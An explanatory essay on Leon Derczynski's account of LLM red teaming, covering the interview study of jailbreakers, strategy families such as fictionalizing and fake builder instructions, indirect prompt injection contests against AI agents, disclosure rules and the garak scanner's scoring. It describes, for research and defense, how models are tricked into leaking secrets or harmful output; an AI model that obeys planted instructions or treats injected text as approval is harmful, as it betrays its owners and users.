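# Leon Derczynski on LLM red teaming: what it is for and what it can prove

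## Who Derczynski is and what he means by LLM red teaming

Leon Derczynski is a computer scientist who works on the security of large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. LLM red teaming means deliberately trying to make an LLM, or a system built on one, fail in order to learn how it can fail. Derczynski's central claim is that red teaming explores how a model can fail and does not measure how secure it is. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, a 2025 post that his employer, the chip maker NVIDIA, lists under his name, states this directly: "The goal of LLM red teaming isn't to quantify security." The reasoning is that a single failure is enough to show that the failure is possible, and red teaming aims to find out what is possible.

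Leon Derczynski is a principal research scientist in LLM security at NVIDIA and a professor of natural language processing at the IT University of Copenhagen, according to his author page on NVIDIA's technical blog. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and language models came out of it. At NVIDIA he heads garak, an open-source program that sends known attacks to a language model and reports which ones worked. He first released it in June 2023, and NVIDIA now supports it.

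Two of his other roles let him help set the field's vocabulary. He is on the core team of the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs, a list of the main security risks in software built on language models. OWASP is a non-profit that has long kept a similar list for web applications. He also founded SIGSEC, the group on NLP security within the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for NLP. One of SIGSEC's stated purposes is to bridge information security and computational linguistics. In the introduction to ACL's *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (2025), Derczynski and his fellow chairs Jekaterina Novikova and Muhao Chen explain that this is necessary because NLP researchers are not automatically experts in security, and people with cybersecurity experience do not learn linguistics or machine learning from it.

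### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that researchers run the same way on each model to compare scores. Derczynski contributes to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its benchmarks, so he is unlikely to oppose benchmarks in general. NVIDIA describes red teaming as a complement to benchmarks.

An attack success rate is the share of attempts with a given attack that make the model fail. If a tester sends the same trick prompt ten times and it works three times, the rate is 30%. *LLM Security*, a tutorial for ACL's 2025 conference, explains that a working exploit against conventional software tends to succeed every time, whereas most attacks on language models succeed only some of the time, because the same input can produce a different output on each run. The rate also depends on what the attacker asks for. Conventional software runs an attacker's code once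 the attacker has found a way to place it on the machine, but an attack prompt may fail when the request is for hate speech and work when the request is for something else.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The tutorial's slightly more formal definition starts with a harmful prompt P and a model M whose safeguards work on P, so that M gives a harmless response, such as a refusal. Jailbreaking is the task of finding a modified prompt P′ that gets the harmful response out of the same model. Under this definition, if M simply answers P, that isn't a jailbreak, because there was no working safeguard to get past. The attacker also works on a finished model, unlike in data poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the text that developers use for training.

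### From war games to chatbots

Red teams began in military exercises and war games, where one group plays the enemy. In cybersecurity, which borrowed the term, a red team simulates real attacks on an organisation to find weaknesses in its defences, while a blue team watches for threats, detects breaches and protects the system.

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) add the third stage in *garak*, their paper describing the scanner. They write that, with language models, "red teaming" generally refers to drawing undesirable behaviour out of a model by interacting with it, typically in a conversation. Because the attacks are mostly a matter of wording, cryptography and internet protocols are of little help, and the potential adversary is anyone with "access to the internet and a decent command of natural language".

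This use of the term dates to at least 2022, a little earlier than the 2023 date NVIDIA gives. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues and, separately, Deep Ganguli and colleagues published papers with "red teaming language models" in their titles, and Derczynski and his co-authors cite both. The US government did adopt the term in 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI called for extensive red-team testing of AI systems before release.

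### What counts as a failure

SIGSEC defines LLM security as "the investigation of the failure modes of LLMs in use", together with the conditions that lead to those failures and the ways of mitigating them. This is broader than traditional cybersecurity, which counts something as an attack only if it affects confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data stay reliable) or availability (systems keep running). If a user talks a chatbot into insulting people, none of these is affected, but the chatbot has failed to behave as its owner wanted, so the failure falls under SIGSEC's definition. *What is LLM security?*, a page in the user guide for the scanner garak, extends the field to the software that runs the model and to the way people deploy the model and use its outputs. The guide describes LLM security as the union of information security and NLP.

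The same wording appears in the ACL tutorial, the garak user guide and the garak paper. Derczynski founded SIGSEC and leads garak, so this repetition is weak evidence that the wider field has settled on the definition.

NVIDIA defines LLM red teaming more specifically, as "systematically testing AI models and systems containing AI models" to identify vulnerabilities and behaviours that pose a risk to the systems running or using those models. The company's AI Red Team developed the definition, drawing on the one SIGSEC uses and on an interview study that Derczynski co-wrote. "Systematically" is an odd word here, because elsewhere in the post NVIDIA calls red teaming an artisanal activity, in which a tester senses that the model is about to refuse and backs off, or senses that it is about to give way and keeps pushing. The definition also mentions only risks to systems, although some of the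 failures NVIDIA lists later in the post, such as bigoted output, mostly hurt people.

The definition has two branches. NVIDIA advises anyone who uses the term to specify the branch, because different audiences assume different ones.

**Security red teaming** tests whether attacks can breach the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a model or the system around it. Suppose a company's assistant summarises documents and can read an internal database. A tester puts a made-up password in the database, then hides a line in a document telling the assistant to include any password it can find. If the made-up password appears in the summary, the attack has breached confidentiality. This attack is a prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction. The work typically needs people with a traditional security background, who can follow up a finding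 and judge what an attacker could do with it.

**Content red teaming** tests whether a model, under pressure from a tester, will produce output that its owner does not want. For example, a tester might talk an airline's chatbot into promising every passenger a free upgrade. NVIDIA counts such promises on the owner's behalf as content failures, even though they leak no secrets and don't interrupt the service. It also counts offensive output, instructions for illegal activities and decisions based on protected characteristics. This branch typically needs a legal team, an ethics team or other experts in the relevant domain to assess what a finding means. In the airline example, lawyers would assess whether the airline has to honour the promise.

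Both the airline and the tester need some idea beforehand of what the chatbot should not do. NVIDIA calls this a behaviour contract, which may be explicit, as in a model card (the document that a developer publishes about a model's uses and limits), or implicit. A more common name is a behaviour policy. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model without a policy has no failure mode, and that getting adversarial content out of it "may be bad form, but it is not a security issue". They build on Eric Wallace and colleagues, who argued that attacks arise from conflicts between the instructions a model gets from the application's builder, its user and its outside tools.

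The position is consistent, but taken literally it would let an owner eliminate failures by promising less. NVIDIA's later wording mostly closes that loophole, since an implicit contract can apply even if the owner never wrote anything down. But that wording also leaves more room to argue about whether an output was a failure.

### What red teaming is for

Derczynski and his four co-authors draw on the British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) to explain the purpose of red teaming. According to the handbook, a formal red team often provides a viewpoint from outside the "home team" of decision-makers and problem solvers. It may challenge assumptions and beliefs, uncover hidden biases, find flaws in logic, widen the search for information, identify alternatives or carry out stress tests. Derczynski and his co-authors note that most of these tasks involve exploration and discovery,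 and they argue that LLM security evaluations should have the same open-ended aims.

This is an argument by analogy, and a skeptic could answer that a language model, unlike a battle plan, is software that anyone can test a thousand times. The part about the home team carries over well, though. Developers who know exactly which security breaches they are looking for, and how to cause them, can design a benchmark for them fairly easily. The authors worry about the breaches that developers have not thought of, and outsiders are useful there because they start from different assumptions.

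Red teaming should lead to a better-informed decision. According to the garak paper, a scan gives a decision-maker a broad idea of a model's vulnerabilities and a firmer basis for writing an organisation's policies for deploying it. NVIDIA says it uses human red teaming in the same way. An LLM red team and an AI red team check the company's models and infrastructure for problems that other tests missed, and the company postpones a release if the model does not perform up to expectations. The findings go into Model Card++, NVIDIA's extended format for model documentation. NVIDIA does not name any model it held back, so outsiders cannot tell how often red teaming has changed a release.

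Somebody in that process also has to judge whether a failure is severe enough to delay a release, which takes more than showing that it can happen. NVIDIA's rule of thumb is that a harm that appears after a single one-sentence exchange is often more concerning than one that takes long, complicated manipulation to bring out.

### The public record, and who wrote it

Derczynski has published most of his work on red teaming with other people. This work begins with *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, a study based on interviews with dozens of people who attack language models. He wrote it with Nanna Inie, the first author, and Jonathan Stray, and its conclusions are as much theirs as his. They released a preprint in 2023, and the journal PLOS One published the final version in 2025.

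The garak paper followed in June 2024. Derczynski wrote it with two NVIDIA colleagues, Erick Galinkin and Jeffrey Martin, and with Subho Majumdar of the company Vijil and Inie of the IT University of Copenhagen. Only Derczynski and Inie co-wrote both papers.

On 9 August 2024, Galinkin and Derczynski demonstrated the garak scanner for 105 minutes at DEF CON, a large hacker conference (Galinkin and Derczynski 2024, *Garak*). They also gave a talk on it at the conference's AI Village. NVIDIA (2024) reported that the two showed attacks on models from several sources, including NVIDIA's own, and that some of these attacks forced a model to generate malware or repeat its training data.

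In the same 2024 post, NVIDIA recommended garak as a way to "concisely quantify the security of various models" and to compare them. This is close to the opposite of what the company published in its 2025 post, and it conflicts with the garak paper, published two months before the 2024 post, in which Derczynski and his co-authors called it pointless to treat garak results as a benchmark. NVIDIA lists both posts under Derczynski's name. The 2024 post covers everything the company did at two conferences, so someone else may well have written the phrase, and the research paper is the better guide to his view. Still, the material under his name has not been entirely consistent on his central claim.

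NVIDIA's definition of LLM red teaming, the ACL tutorial and SIGSEC's first workshop, held on 1 August, all date from 2025. The definition comes from NVIDIA's AI Red Team. The tutorial is best treated as joint work, like the workshop's introduction, which Derczynski signed with Novikova and Chen. In the record, he speaks for himself alone only in his 2026 posts on the social network Bluesky.

His employer, NVIDIA, also has an interest in the subject. It publishes garak, a scanner that finds failures, and NeMo Guardrails, a platform developers use to block jailbreaks and unwanted content. NVIDIA recommends both at the end of the 2025 post, along with its NVIDIA AI Enterprise suite. Because it offers protective software, NVIDIA benefits from the idea that a perfect benchmark score never shows that a model is secure. But the idea also limits what NVIDIA can promise for its own scanner. Derczynski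 and colleagues write that garak cannot give comprehensive answers about a model's security, and that they designed it to be part of a human assessment.

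## What interviews with attackers show about hobbyists and communities

Derczynski's account of red teaming draws its evidence about attackers mostly from one interview study. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) asked 28 people how and why they attacked language models. Many were hobbyists who weren't employed to break models and usually did it out of curiosity or for fun. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had formal teams for this work.

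### Who took part and how the researchers worked

The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking. At the end of each interview, they asked who else might have something to say, a method called snowball sampling. They stopped after 28 interviews because new ones were adding little. The method suits a small community whose members know each other, but it is unlikely to reach attackers who work alone and don't discuss what they do.

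The interviewees included professors, software engineers, a penetration tester, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Eight had doctorates, and two gave high school as their highest education. Some worked on a company's red team, so not all of them were hobbyists. Twenty-four were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview.

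Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a sociological method that builds an account from interview material instead of testing a hypothesis against it. They used software to transcribe 1,603 minutes of video, about 57 minutes per person. They then read the transcripts and labelled anything that seemed relevant, applying 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages. Finally, they grouped the labels into 16 categories and worked out how these related to the activity they were studying: what causes it, what shapes it, how people do it and what results from it.

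After the first three interviews were labelled, the two original researchers invited one of the interviewees to join them as an analyst and co-author because of his knowledge of the subject. This was evidently Jonathan Stray, since the acknowledgements list him among the participants. One of the three people interpreting the data had therefore also supplied some of it.

Inie and colleagues mostly avoid saying how many people did or thought something. They argue that if a single practitioner works in a certain way, then that is a way of doing it. The study can therefore show that a practice exists, but it is a poor guide to how common the practice is. Derczynski reasons about model failures in the same way, and the same limit applies.

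The paper reports 12 strategies and 35 techniques, but its table lists one technique under two strategies, so only 34 are distinct. The peer-reviewed version, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), *Summon a demon and bind it*, also reports 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

### Five traits and several motives

When the researchers asked what the activity was called, six people said "prompt engineering" and four said "red teaming". Others offered at least 18 other names, including scrying and spellcasting. The researchers chose "LLM red teaming" because of five traits they found in the interviews.

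The activity is limit-seeking, meaning that people try to get a model to do something its creators did not want. It is non-malicious, in that the interviewees said they had no interest in causing harm. It is manual, since people write the prompts themselves. It is a team effort even without a formal team, because people borrow and modify each other's prompts and are careful about giving credit. The work seemed too unplanned to call "engineering", and it takes what the paper calls an alchemist mindset, a willingness to mix things and see what happens without knowing why any of it works.

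Most interviewees attacked models mainly because they enjoyed it. One described getting trapped for an hour or two in a kind of trance, trying variations on a question he had not meant to pursue. Others worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in public. Some also had outside rewards, such as a salary, the hope of being hired, or attention on social media.

Several interviewees doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press coverage, was the most serious problem. They were more concerned about misinformation, automated hacking and how easy it is to attack any system that takes instructions in ordinary language. Inie and colleagues point out that someone who spends twenty turns goading a model into a toxic reply probably won't be shocked by it. NVIDIA's later rule of thumb about severity reflects the same reasoning. But Inie and colleagues add that a model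 that reveals sensitive information after twenty turns is still a significant risk, because nobody can predict when it will happen next.

### The strategies and the demon

Inie and colleagues sort the attacks into five families:

- **Language** strategies change the form of the request, for instance by putting it in code, or add text that the model treats as an instruction from the system's builder.
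- **Rhetoric** covers moves that might also work on a person, such as persuasion, distraction and asking for slightly more each time.
- **Possible worlds** strategies describe a setting in which different rules apply.
- **Fictionalizing** strategies stay closer to home and use a familiar genre or role.
- **Stratagems** exploit how models produce text, for example by asking again in the hope of a different answer.

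Interviewees expected individual prompts to stop working quickly, often within weeks. The paper's claim is that the strategies last longer.

The demon in the title comes from an interviewee who divided an attack into two steps. The attacker first summons the demon with prompts that set a task or describe a scene, then binds it by trying to make the model do something particular. The metaphor suggests a power that the attacker doesn't understand and may fail to control. The same interviewee thought that talk of magic helped people stay honest about how little they knew.

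Interviewees used the language of magic less often than they described the model as a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to bypass, which fits security work better. In an interview with Dolan (2025), published as *LLM red teamers* by the news site PsyPost, Inie said that more senior interviewees were more likely to use the language of magic. She took it as a way of describing gaps in people's understanding. The magic metaphor is very weak evidence about how models work.

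### From a private chat to a reviewed paper

The ACL tutorial, *LLM Security*, sets out the usual path of a new attack:

| Time | Where the attack appears | What readers get |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Small Discord groups and private red-team chats | A bare demonstration that it works |
| Days 1–7 | Social media | Much the same, of variable quality |
| Days 30–90 | Preprints | More proof, but no peer review |
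| Days 100–400 or more | Reviewed papers and company publications | A general analysis across several models |

Major model providers tend to react in the first week, according to the tutorial. With luck, the provider has fixed the weakness by the time a reviewed paper comes out. People who learn about attacks only from journals and conferences are therefore reading about old attacks.

The slide cites no data for these ranges, but the interviews support the general picture. One interviewee described the active scene as "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter". Another, who worked on a professional red team, said the team had first used an academic framework, then gone back to doing what Twitter users had been doing for six months. This is a direct report of professionals learning from hobbyists, though from only one team. The interview study took about ten months to reach a preprint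 and two years to reach a journal.

Academic papers miss some of this knowledge for social reasons. According to the tutorial, preprints often claim novelty without any connection to the places where the attack first circulated. The interviews suggest a second reason, that much of the knowledge was never written up. Most interviewees had no system for tracking their prompts or results, and their records were scattered across notes and screenshots. Skilled attackers also relied on intuition about which approach would work, which a list of successful prompts does not capture.

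The scene is now larger than the one the study described. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast with the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, describes a Discord community of 40,000 members and a collective of 28 "white-hat" hackers, who aim to improve security. A dozen people can plausibly all know each other, but 40,000 can't, so a snowball sample would probably give a less complete picture today.

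### Telling the developer first

Open sharing helps attackers as well as defenders. The tutorial therefore argues for coordinated disclosure, which means telling a system's owner about a weakness and allowing time for a fix before making the weakness public. People in conventional cybersecurity have debated this for decades, and researchers there commonly allow 30 to 90 days before they release the details and get the credit.

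NLP researchers had not made a habit of coordinated disclosure. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), which Derczynski co-wrote, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on NLP security and found none that reported a coordinated disclosure, even among those on commercial models. This overstates the problem somewhat, since some papers attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, and other researchers may have contacted a developer without saying so. About half of the 80 papers did not discuss ethics at all.

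On 25 April 2025, ACL made disclosure a condition of publication. The rule is part of the *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (2024) by Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, who also chair the committee responsible for it. Authors must try to contact the developer at least 30 days before they first publish the attack anywhere, including as a preprint, and must record whom they contacted, how and when, and the dates of any response. The waiting period can overlap with peer review, so it need not delay a paper much. The rule covers only specific, previously unpublished adversarial techniques, so a model behaving badly without one does not count as a vulnerability to disclose.

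This should work for attacks that academics invent. It does much less about attacks that start in a Discord group, because ACL's rules don't bind the people there, and by the tutorial's timetable the attack is public within a week. A hobbyist who posts a jailbreak on social media notifies the developer and everyone else at the same time. Inie and colleagues still credit this openness with helping developers fix vulnerabilities, and say it is part of the reason many of the techniques they recorded no longer work.

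Pliny's collective favours radical transparency, which is hard to reconcile with a waiting period. Derczynski favours openness in access to models, and remarked in 2026 that open models keep closed ones accountable. That does not settle when someone should publish an attack.

### How well "non-malicious" holds up

The non-malicious trait is the weakest finding of the five. The researchers recruited people who discussed their attacks in public, which a criminal has little reason to do. A criminal also has little reason to confess in a recorded interview, as Inie and colleagues acknowledge. They also write that if people did not share the practice openly, it would not fit the definition of red teaming. Under that definition a malicious attacker is not a red teamer, so no malicious attacker could count against the claim. The claim works as a statement of professional norms, but a company can't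 use it to estimate what share of the people attacking its chatbot mean well.

Later uses of the definition have tended to omit this qualification. Lent and colleagues cite the study and define LLM red teaming as limit-seeking, manual and non-malicious, but they don't mention how the interviewees were chosen. Derczynski said in 2026 that the study had proved foundational, and there is some evidence for this. NVIDIA's definition draws on the study, although he contributed to both that definition and the paper by Lent and colleagues. Researchers at Dreadnode, an AI red-teaming company, also cite the study in work he did not write, which is better evidence of wider influence.

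### Manual against automated attacks

Inie and colleagues' description of red teaming as manual partly reflects their choice to study people who wrote prompts by hand. Dreadnode's study is also the best test of that description. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, Dreadnode's practice platform. Its 30 challenges involved tasks such as extracting a secret from a protected model, which users attempted either by typing into a chat window or by running a program.

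Users who worked entirely by hand solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried, while those who used any automation solved 69.5%. These rates treat all of one user's work on one challenge as a single case, and count a mix of manual and automated work as automated. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Pure automation had a higher success rate (76.9%) than the mixed approach (63.1%). This is slightly at odds with the authors' advice to combine the two, though people may have turned to automation only once they were stuck.

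The gap probably overstates the effect of automation. People who wrote a program were already committed, while the manual failures include people who gave up after three tries. The researchers also used the number of requests to help decide which sessions were automated, so persistence itself made a session more likely to be labelled automated. They acknowledge that people tend to automate the harder challenges, which makes a direct comparison difficult in either direction.

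Automation also took far more attempts. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 for automated work and 8 for manual work. They call these averages per session, but the numbers match the study's total only if they are averages for each user on each challenge. If so, automated efforts took roughly 680 attempts per challenge solved, and manual ones about 17. Manual solutions were also quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6, but easy challenges account for some of the difference.

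"Manual" fairly described what most people did even in 2024 and early 2025, when only about 5% of the efforts on Crucible involved automation. But it is a poor requirement, because people who leave automation out will miss things. On one challenge, 56% of those who used automation succeeded, while nobody working by hand did. The winner of a DEF CON red-teaming contest, writing in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, started by trying to jailbreak the model and called automatic testing "a huge boost".

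The ACL tutorial similarly describes people as expensive but good at inventing new attacks, and automatic methods as cheap to scale but weak at exploring unknown kinds of failure. One system it presents, WildTeaming, combines the two by taking real users' tactics from conversation logs and recombining them automatically. It found 5,700 clusters of tactics this way.

### What paid crowds add

The interviews also predate most AI agents, which are systems in which a model can use tools such as email or a database. The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran a contest to test such agents. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models between 8 March and 6 April 2025, for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every type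 of behaviour the organisers targeted.

With a crowd this large, the organisers could test things that 28 interviews couldn't. They tried attacks made for one model on all the others and found that those which beat the more robust models tended to beat the weaker ones too. Instructions hidden in outside material, such as a document or web page, succeeded 27.1% of the time, against 5.7% for instructions typed directly to the model. One of Inie's interviewees had warned in the winter of 2022–23 that people should not build some applications at all while this weakness had no fix. That warning has proved much more accurate than the view of another interviewee, who wondered whether prompt injection was already finished.

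The contest also partly tests the study's strategy families. One of the most common successful methods was text posing as new instructions from the system's builder, which belongs to the language family from the interviews. Another, which the interviewees did not describe, imitated the model's written reasoning so that the model would treat a harmful request as already approved. The broad strategies seem to have lasted, but a list from early 2023 is no longer complete.

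A paid crowd still depends on a few skilled people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. A small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, so the crowd showed no sign of running out of attacks. The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, gave the full set to UK AISI and its US counterpart, and published only 95 attacks that had not worked on any closed model. Unlike a Discord group, a contest can impose that kind of disclosure on its participants.

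Prizes also change what people look for. In both contests the organisers decided beforehand what would count as a failure, and in the 2025 one they paid for speed and for the number of successes. This works well for finding many ways to cause a known harm, but it gives nobody a reason to look for harms that are not on the list, as many of Inie's interviewees did for fun. Inie and colleagues raised the same concern about an earlier contest, HackAPrompt, where the goal was almost always to make the model print one specific phrase.

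## Why he says red teaming is not benchmarking

A contest with a fixed list of failures is already halfway to a benchmark. Derczynski's position is that red teaming should look for failures nobody has put on a list yet. The ACL tutorial, *LLM Security*, sets the two activities side by side:

| | Benchmarking | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the test | Gives the same results | Gives updated results |
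| Comparing models | Possible | Possible for a short time |
| Ageing | Researchers overfit to the test, and it expires | Developers update the tool constantly |
| Goal | To measure something | To find something new |

Overfitting here means getting better at a test without getting better at what the test is meant to measure. The presenters add that researchers could overfit only to what they have already discovered, which is no longer interesting. The first row simplifies a little, because a language model's output varies, so even its benchmark score changes between runs.

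### Why a test set loses value

NVIDIA starts from the claim that the range of possible attacks is infinite. People keep developing new ways to breach systems, and anyone can rearrange or extend a piece of text without limit. A test set is finite, so it covers only a small part of what an attacker might try.

This alone doesn't rule out measurement. A pollster can learn a lot about millions of voters from a thousand of them, provided the thousand are a random sample. But attackers don't choose prompts at random, and a success rate depends on who chose the attacks as well as on the model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks from 67 components and ran them on four leading models for FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as explosives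 or cyberattacks. For the model Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 attacks assembled mostly at random (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 (77%) that an experienced red-teamer assembled from the same components.

NVIDIA points out that developers can also patch a deployed model against the prompts in a published test set, or train on them. Either will raise the score, whether or not the fix works on other prompts.

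In an appendix to the garak paper, Derczynski and colleagues compare this to dataset "rot" in machine learning, where a test becomes less representative of its task because researchers have fitted their methods to it. Their example is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that was for years a standard test of image recognition. As developers fix the problems that a set of prompts exposes, scores rise and less of the set represents the real world, until a model has a high score on a test of which only a tiny part reflects how it would perform today. They regard this as natural and acceptable, as long as readers of the scores are aware of it.

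Suppose a model passes 600 of 1,000 published prompts, and its developer trains the next version on all 1,000 until it passes 950. The new score of 95% could mean that the model is much safer because it learned something that applies to other prompts too. But the model could get the same score by only learning to recognise those 1,000 prompts, and then an attacker who writes new ones would find it about as vulnerable as before.

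The appendix doesn't measure this decay for any particular test set, so its argument is by analogy. The practice of Timm and colleagues gives it some support. They adapted most of the public attacks they collected because they expected providers to have patched the exact versions in circulation. They kept the underlying mechanisms, which fits the interview study's claim that strategies outlast individual prompts. The argument is a good reason to distrust old public test sets, but a weaker reason to distrust measurement in general, because it applies much less to tests whose owners keep the prompts secret or replace them regularly.

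### What high and low scores show

NVIDIA therefore concludes that low marks on a security benchmark indicate weaknesses, but even full marks don't show that a model is secure. One working attack proves a weakness, but no finite list of prompts can rule out every possible attack.

The claim about low marks holds only if the scoring is correct and the behaviour breaks the owner's policy, conditions that NVIDIA doesn't state explicitly. A description of violence, for example, might not break the policy for a tool for writing crime novels.

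The claim about full marks is right that they can't prove a model is secure, but it goes too far in ruling them out as evidence. NVIDIA writes that running a battery of existing prompts "can never indicate security". In FAR.AI's tests, neither the random attacks nor the red-teamer's attacks produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so withstanding the random attacks did predict passing the harder test. The prediction was fairly easy, though, because both sets of attacks used the same components and neither included methods that adapt to the model's replies. A month earlier, Franco (2026) had concluded in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* that sustained automated attacks still reliably break even the best-tested models. A high score is some evidence that a model resists attacks like those in the test, and much weaker evidence that it resists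 other kinds.

### One question's path through garak

garak's *What is red-teaming?*, a page in the user guide, gives the cost and scarcity of skilled human red-teamers as the reason to automate "some of the basics".

Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that sends packets of data across a network and analyses what comes back. garak does the same with prompts and replies, using four main kinds of component. A generator connects garak to the model or application under test. A probe sends prompts designed to bring out one kind of failure. A buff changes those prompts before they reach the target, for instance by paraphrasing them. A detector checks each reply for the failure the probe targets.

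The paper prints a log entry from a scan of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that shows most of these in use. The probe came from a family called snowball, which tests whether a model gives wrong answers to mathematical problems. It sent the question "Is 7253 a prime number?" The generator passed this to the model and collected ten answers. The entry doesn't mention a buff, which could have put the question into lower case or another language. At least one answer was that 7253 is not prime because it is divisible by 19 and 383. In fact 7253 is prime, and 19 × 383 is 7277.

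The detector, DontStartNo, evidently checks whether a reply opens with "No". It gave this reply a score of 1, meaning a hit. This check is enough if the probe asks only about prime numbers, because "No" is then always wrong. A reply that worked through the arithmetic before reaching the same wrong answer would probably go undetected. Other detectors use trained classifiers, which handle varied wording better but also make mistakes. The paper describes automatic detection of failures as a severely challenging open problem.

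garak records every prompt and reply in a report file, copies the hits to a separate hit log and builds a web page that summarises the run, with the worst results first. If seven of the ten answers had been wrong (an invented figure), the result for this question would be 3 out of 10, a failure rate of 70%. The hit log for the real scan had 11,426 entries. Somebody then has to read through them and decide which ones matter.

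The tool had nearly 120 probes when Derczynski and Galinkin demonstrated it at DEF CON in 2024, according to NVIDIA. Release 0.18.0 of garak, current in December 2026, has more than 190, which now also cover audio and AI agents. Users can test anything from a bare model to a complete application with its guardrails and tools.

The developers have also started work on context-aware scanning, which was still experimental and incomplete in July 2026. As garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* explains, this separates an attack's technique (how the attacker delivers the request) from its intent (the behaviour the attacker wants), so a user can try one technique, such as a role-play about a grandmother, with many intents. The developers also want to know how a model responds to the same request without an attack technique. This baseline should make garak's success rates more meaningful, because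 without it they can count requests the model would have granted anyway as successful attacks.

### Scores from a tool that isn't a benchmark

Derczynski and colleagues say it would be pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark, partly because users configure each run differently and the output should vary with the context. A failure may matter in one application and be irrelevant in another, so they see no meaning in ranking outputs as more or less harmful. They also cite Deborah Raji and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that benchmarks don't meaningfully measure a model's general capabilities. Every new model phrases its output differently, which can change a detector's accuracy, so a difference between two models' scores may come from the detector.

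The point about configuration is the weakest of these, because two users can agree on the same settings. The point about detectors is harder to answer, and it also applies to most automated benchmarks.

The same paper nevertheless has a table of toxicity rates for seven models, described in the text as "benchmark results". They come from a probe that uses a small attacking model, based on GPT-2, to provoke toxic replies from the target in conversation. The rates range from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model from Meta. Each model had twenty conversations of five exchanges, or about 100 replies, according to the caption, but only ten conversations according to the text. Even with 100 replies per model, the gap between GPT-3.5's 1.0% and GPT-4's 2.9% is about two replies, too few to show that GPT-4 is more toxic.

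The table does show that the probe got toxic replies from every model in it. That is a discovery in Derczynski's sense if the toxicity detector was right, but the paper says the detector's quality is unknown. "Benchmark" may just be a loose choice of word here, but a table of rates by model encourages readers to rank the models.

Since then, garak's developers have added more scoring. AppSec Santa, a directory of security software, reports that version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals for attack success rates, which show how far a measured rate could be off by chance. The larger change is relative scoring, which the ACL tutorial introduces with an imagined user's question, "I got 67% - is that good??"

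To answer this, the developers run garak on a group of recent models, which they call a bag, and compare the target with the group. Under the rules in the tutorial, the bag has at most two models from any provider, covers a range of sizes and excludes models that are 12 months old or more. All but one, from OpenAI, have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them. The developers re-run the bag every few months. For each pair of probe and detector, they calculate:

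Z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

The score is the target's pass rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. The mean is the bag's average pass rate, and the standard deviation measures how much the bag's pass rates vary. A Z of 0 is average, a positive Z is better than average and a negative Z is worse.

Suppose a model passes 67% of attempts on a probe where the bag has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 8. Its Z is (67 − 80) / 8 = −1.6, well below average. Now suppose another model passes 30% on a probe where the mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 5. Its Z is (30 − 15) / 5 = +3.0, far above average, although it fails 70% of attempts.

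The Z-score also changes with the bag used for comparison. If a later bag has a mean of 88 and a standard deviation of 6, the first model's Z-score becomes −3.5, even though it still scores 67%.

A strongly negative Z is useful because it means other developers have blocked attacks that this model lets through. A positive Z doesn't show whether the model is safe enough to deploy. It is also a poor guide to how the model compares with leading closed models, since the bag consists mostly of open ones. garak's *Calibration*, the documentation page on these scores, interprets them by assuming that pass rates roughly follow a bell curve, which may not be true of a small group of models. If every model in the bag has the same pass rate, the standard deviation is zero and the formula doesn't work, so garak's developers set a minimum standard deviation.

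garak even produces a single overall score from 1 to 5. It grades each pass rate and each Z from 1 (awful) to 5 (great) and keeps the lower of the two grades, so an excellent Z can't make up for a 70% failure rate. It then combines the grades using a harmonic mean, a kind of average that low values pull down sharply. Grades of 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3.7 but a harmonic mean of 2.1. Finally, it gives the most important tier of probes twice the weight of the next tier and leaves out the rest.

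garak's developers offer the overall score reluctantly. *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* calls relying on it instead of the full report "a security risk - without exceptions". garak scores are deliberately not stable over time, and the same model will most likely get a worse overall score from a newer version of garak. Users should compare overall scores only between runs that use the same version and configuration.

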